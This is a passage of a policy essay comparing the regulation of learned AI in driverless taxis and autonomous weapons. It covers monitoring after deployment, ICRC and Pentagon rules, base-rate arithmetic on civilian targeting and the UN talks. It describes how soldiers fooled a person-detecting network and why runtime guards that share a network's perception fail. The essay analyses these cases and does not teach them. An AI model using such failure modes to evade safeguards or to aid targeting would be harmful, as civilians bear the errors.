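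Regulators are also looking for warning signs that apply to driving in general. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes tests on a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. This measure is useful for rear-end crashes, but it does not detect other dangerous behaviour, such as a taxi passing a stopped school bus.

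Monitoring can also miss a failure, because if the network never detects the bus, the taxi has no disappearing signal to record. The company therefore also needs reports from schools, police and other drivers. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (April 2026) described safety assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational".

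Updates make monitoring more important. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an audited management system for AI, so that regulators would not have to approve each updated model again. Manufacturers could then correct faults quickly. But Waymo's repeated attempts to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes show that a correction can fail, so a company should at least have to show what an update changes and monitor the result closely.

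### What a learned component may decide alone

| | Aviation: draft ED-324/ARP6983 | Roads: UN rules |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of learning | Supervised only, no learning in service | No particular technology required or excluded |
| Worst failure a learned component may cause by itself | Major | No fixed limit, if the safety case shows no unreasonable risk |
| One network in full control | Outside the standard where its failure could be hazardous or catastrophic | Possible |

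The UN rules therefore do not rule out an end-to-end network that makes every driving decision, even though one mistake could kill someone. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the drafting group consider specific requirements for end-to-end systems, because investigators may struggle to find out why a vehicle driven by one crashed or to reproduce what the system did.

The difference between the sectors is partly justified. Airliners already fly very safely with conventional software and trained pilots, so a learned controller would add little safety and could reduce it. On the road, human drivers kill many people, written rules cover the variety of streets poorly, and a car can often stop when its software is uncertain. Refusing learned control there could lead to more deaths than allowing it.

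This is a reason to accept more uncertainty on the road, but it does not make the evidence stronger. Aviation regulators try to settle whether an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers, whereas the UN rules leave part of that question to monitoring once vehicles are on the road. Monitoring protects people only if a regulator can restrict the vehicles as soon as the safety case proves wrong, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways.

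## Does the case hold for weapons?

California could bar Waymo from its freeways because the state does not run the taxis. Weapons rarely have such an independent regulator. The government that wants to use a weapon usually also decides whether it is safe enough, and most of the people the weapon could kill by mistake have no say.

The ICRC position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (first published in October 2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A drone that only navigates by itself, or locks on to a target a person has already chosen, falls outside this definition.

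### Why war is a harder test

An enemy has every reason to fool a weapon, a problem that driverless taxis seldom face from other road users. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how a system that engineers had spent days training to detect people failed to detect any of the eight US Marines who tried to sneak up on it. Some somersaulted towards it, some hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

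Enemy deception makes error rates from testing unreliable, because those rates apply only when difficult cases turn up by chance. If a network misreads one in a thousand views of a vehicle, an opponent who discovers that view can present it every time. The ICRC adds that hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with enemy systems make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than similar machines are in peacetime.

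Realistic test data are also scarce. A taxi company can drive millions of miles on the streets it will serve, but an army cannot test a weapon in the conditions of a future war. In Ukraine both sides use tanks of the same Soviet designs, so a network that recognises such a tank perfectly may still fail to identify which side it belongs to. Good data are hard to collect even after the weapon is in service, because an exploding drone destroys its own equipment and often nobody can safely inspect the place it hit.

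A driverless taxi that brakes for an imaginary obstacle usually causes only a delay. A weapon that fires on a false alarm can kill a family, even though firing would have been the right action against a tank. Holding fire is a simple fallback that protects bystanders, but it can leave a ship defenceless against a real missile.

The law adds a further difficulty, because attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A warship is a military target by nature, but a bus becomes one only through its use, and it looks the same whether it carries soldiers or commuters. The law also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A network could learn to recognise some signs of surrender, such as raised hands, but a picture does not show the military advantage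 of an attack, which depends on the commander's plans.

### The constraints on earlier weapons

In 2017 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some part of targeting. The ICRC says 49 of them met its definition of an autonomous weapon. Most used simple sensors and written rules to recognise objects such as missiles, aircraft and radars. Some countries also had sentry guns that could pick out people, but a person had to authorise each shot.

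Armies made these weapons tolerable mainly by restricting their use.

| Usual constraint | Why it helps | What loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow task, such as stopping missiles | Speed and path are often enough to identify the target | Networks that search for many kinds of target |
| Only objects as targets | A warship or radar stays a military target | Networks that recognise people and ordinary vehicles |
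| Few civilians nearby | A mistake seldom hits anyone the law protects | Confidence that the network can tell them apart |
| Short operation in a fixed place | Little can change after activation | Drones that circle and search |
| Live supervision | A person can cancel the attack | Jamming that cuts the radio link |

The longer a weapon searches and the larger the area it covers, the more chances it has to strike the wrong target, and the two effects multiply. Suppose that, in each square kilometre, a civilian vehicle that the weapon would mistake for a target passes once every 100 hours. A weapon that watches one square kilometre for ten minutes has about a 1 in 600 chance of meeting one. A drone with equally good recognition software that searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours would meet ten if it could see the whole area at once.

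The constraints do not remove all the danger. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly jets in 2003 had a narrow task, written rules and live supervision.

### What learned recognition changes

A camera with a trained network can recognise a truck that gives off no radar signal, which makes it tempting to use weapons against more kinds of target and in busier places. The network's accuracy in tests can make this wider use look safer than it is.

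Suppose a network recognises 95 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian ones for military. On a stretch of front line with 90 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, it would select:

90 × 0.95 = 85.5 military and 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 civilian.

About one attack in 860 would be on civilians. In a town with 10 military vehicles and 990 civilian ones, the same network would select:

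10 × 0.95 = 9.5 military and 990 × 0.01 = 9.9 civilian.

More than half of the attacks would now be on civilians. To bring the share back down to one in 860, developers would have to make false alarms about 900 times rarer. To show that they had succeeded, they would have to test the network on about 270,000 independent civilian vehicles without a mistake, and the result would hold only while the enemy did nothing to confuse the network.

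### Ukraine and other wars

The best-documented use of learned recognition in Ukraine is terminal guidance. A pilot chooses a target through the drone's camera, and a neural network then tracks it and steers the drone over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The study relied heavily on interviews, so these figures are weaker evidence than a controlled trial. They also cover only targets that people chose, so they don't measure how well a machine would choose.

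There is less evidence that drones choose targets themselves. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that Russia's V2U attack drone could search for and select targets using AI. Investigators can identify the computer in a wrecked drone, but it is much harder to establish that no person had chosen the target it attacked. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link, but it did not establish that one had killed anybody in this way.

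Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have been used in some conflicts, though not widely. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned in a joint appeal published by the ICRC that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting people autonomously. The warning is consistent with the ICRC's view that autonomous weapons are already in use, because most of the known ones attack objects rather than people.

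Weapons that use machine learning to home in on a target chosen by a person are well established, as are weapons that hunt radars by their radio signals without any learning. Public evidence that learned systems regularly select people as targets on their own is still weak. The difference between a drone that tracks a chosen target and one that finds its own may be only a software setting, so armies could switch between them quickly and without outsiders noticing.

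### The ICRC's argument

The ICRC argued in 2019 that every autonomous weapon is unpredictable in the broad sense, because its surroundings determine what it hits and when. It also argued that machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense. The ICRC doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with the law except in the narrowest tasks and simplest places.

The ICRC argues that people must judge whether an attack is lawful. Because no person makes any further choice after the weapon is activated, a commander must be able to foresee that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The ICRC concludes that this is possible only under strict limits, and that a user who cannot understand, predict or explain the weapon's output is practically firing blind.

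The argument is strongest against weapons that keep learning after activation, or swarms whose members interact in unplanned ways. It is weaker against a network that developers have frozen before release, because testers can measure its errors. If such a network searches for warships in an empty stretch of sea, a commander may be able to foresee its effects well without knowing what each artificial neuron does. A landmine is far more dangerous to civilians than this network would be, even though the way a landmine works can be fully explained.

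A treaty's effect therefore depends on what "explain" means. A treaty that required users to be able to explain each output would rule out nearly all learned target recognition, while one that required them only to be able to foresee and limit the effects would allow it in narrow conditions. The draft text before the UN in 2026 contained both ideas. One paragraph banned weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and another called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

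The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale, a ban on use where civilians are present, and effective supervision with a way to switch the weapon off. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) supported the UN draft as a basis for negotiation, but objected that it did not ban the targeting of people and that negotiators had removed an earlier clause restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

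### Could precision save civilians?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known argument on the other side in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He reasons that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. It may also have better sensors than a soldier, and it feels no fear or anger. He points to a survey of US troops in Iraq in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians. In some situations, soldiers behave badly enough that an imperfect machine might do better.

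Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that blocks any attack the rules do not permit. Like any runtime guard that shares the network's perception, it would fail to block an attack on a bus that the network had labelled as a troop carrier. Arkin has also supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they can follow the law better than soldiers do.

The United States made a related case to the UN in *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018). It pointed to more accurate strikes, munitions that can disarm themselves, and better information about where civilians are. The ICRC agrees that military uses of AI may bring benefits if they help armies spare civilians.

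Bondar's figures allow a rough test of the argument. Suppose an army wants 75 hits, and its pilots pick a wrong target 2 per cent of the time.

| | 15% of drones hit | 75% of drones hit |
|---|---|---|
| Drones needed | 500 | 100 |
| Drones that miss | 425 | 25 |
| Hits on wrongly chosen targets | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Better guidance cuts the misses by a factor of 17, which could spare many people if the drones that miss land in a town. It doesn't help people the pilots mistook for the enemy. To help them, the machine would have to identify targets better, which depends on context that a camera often can't capture.

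The gains in the table also don't require the machine to choose the target. A person can do that and leave the aiming to a network, so precision is a good argument for learned guidance and a much weaker one for autonomous selection. Defenders of autonomous selection can reply that jamming often prevents a pilot from seeing the target, and that an army without autonomous drones might use unguided artillery instead. This reply is reasonable where the alternative is artillery, but in other cases the army would not have attacked, and the autonomous drone adds to the harm.

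Arkin's point about self-preservation has limits too. An air defence system protects the people around it, so waiting to fire puts them at risk even though the machine doesn't need to protect itself. Commanders also set the confidence threshold the software must meet before it fires, and they may lower it if the software misses too many real targets.

Machines might still spare more civilians than soldiers would, particularly when the targets are missiles or warships, but nobody has shown this for attacks on people or on vehicles in towns. Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers because police reports and mileage data exist for the same streets. To make a similar comparison, armies would need records of whom soldiers and machines attacked in similar conditions, with reliable findings on who was a civilian. Without those records, others cannot check a government's claim of a humanitarian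 benefit.

### What the Pentagon requires

US policy is in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgement beforehand by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon, so a person does not have to approve each attack.

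The directive requires developers to verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. After software changes, they must check that safety features still work. If the weapon cannot complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask for further instructions. These requirements address the right problems, but the directive sets no maximum failure rate, so their effect depends largely on how much testing officials accept as enough.

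The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised weapons, such as those that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The 2023 text was still in force in late February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in describing its agreement with the Pentagon. The department can change this policy without a vote in Congress, although Congress has required notice of any change.

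The AI company Anthropic sought a firmer limit, asking the Pentagon for assurances that its Claude models would not control fully autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that today's most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, but accepted that the weapons might one day be important for defence. The Pentagon replied that it must be free to use the models for any lawful purpose and that a supplier could not set military policy. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation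 Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The two rulings reportedly rested on free speech and supply security, so they leave open whether the models are reliable enough to control a weapon.

### The UN talks

Countries negotiate about autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for negotiations based on that draft grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. In September 2026 all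 128 agreed on a text after talks led by the Netherlands, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The next step was a review conference in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported this or were open to it. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

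The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia held that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss chair called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

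Russia and the ICRC agree, correctly, that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether its general duties are enough. The duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers does not specify how long a drone may search or what error rate is acceptable, so each government can decide these questions in its own favour. A treaty with limits on time, area and targets would give commanders and outside investigators more definite rules to check, though nobody could easily verify the software inside a drone.

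Some observers and former officers want states to consider negotiating outside the consensus system. Supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did this and got a treaty quickly, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since withdrawn from it, citing the threat from Russia. States could negotiate a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, but the countries developing the most advanced ones would probably not join.
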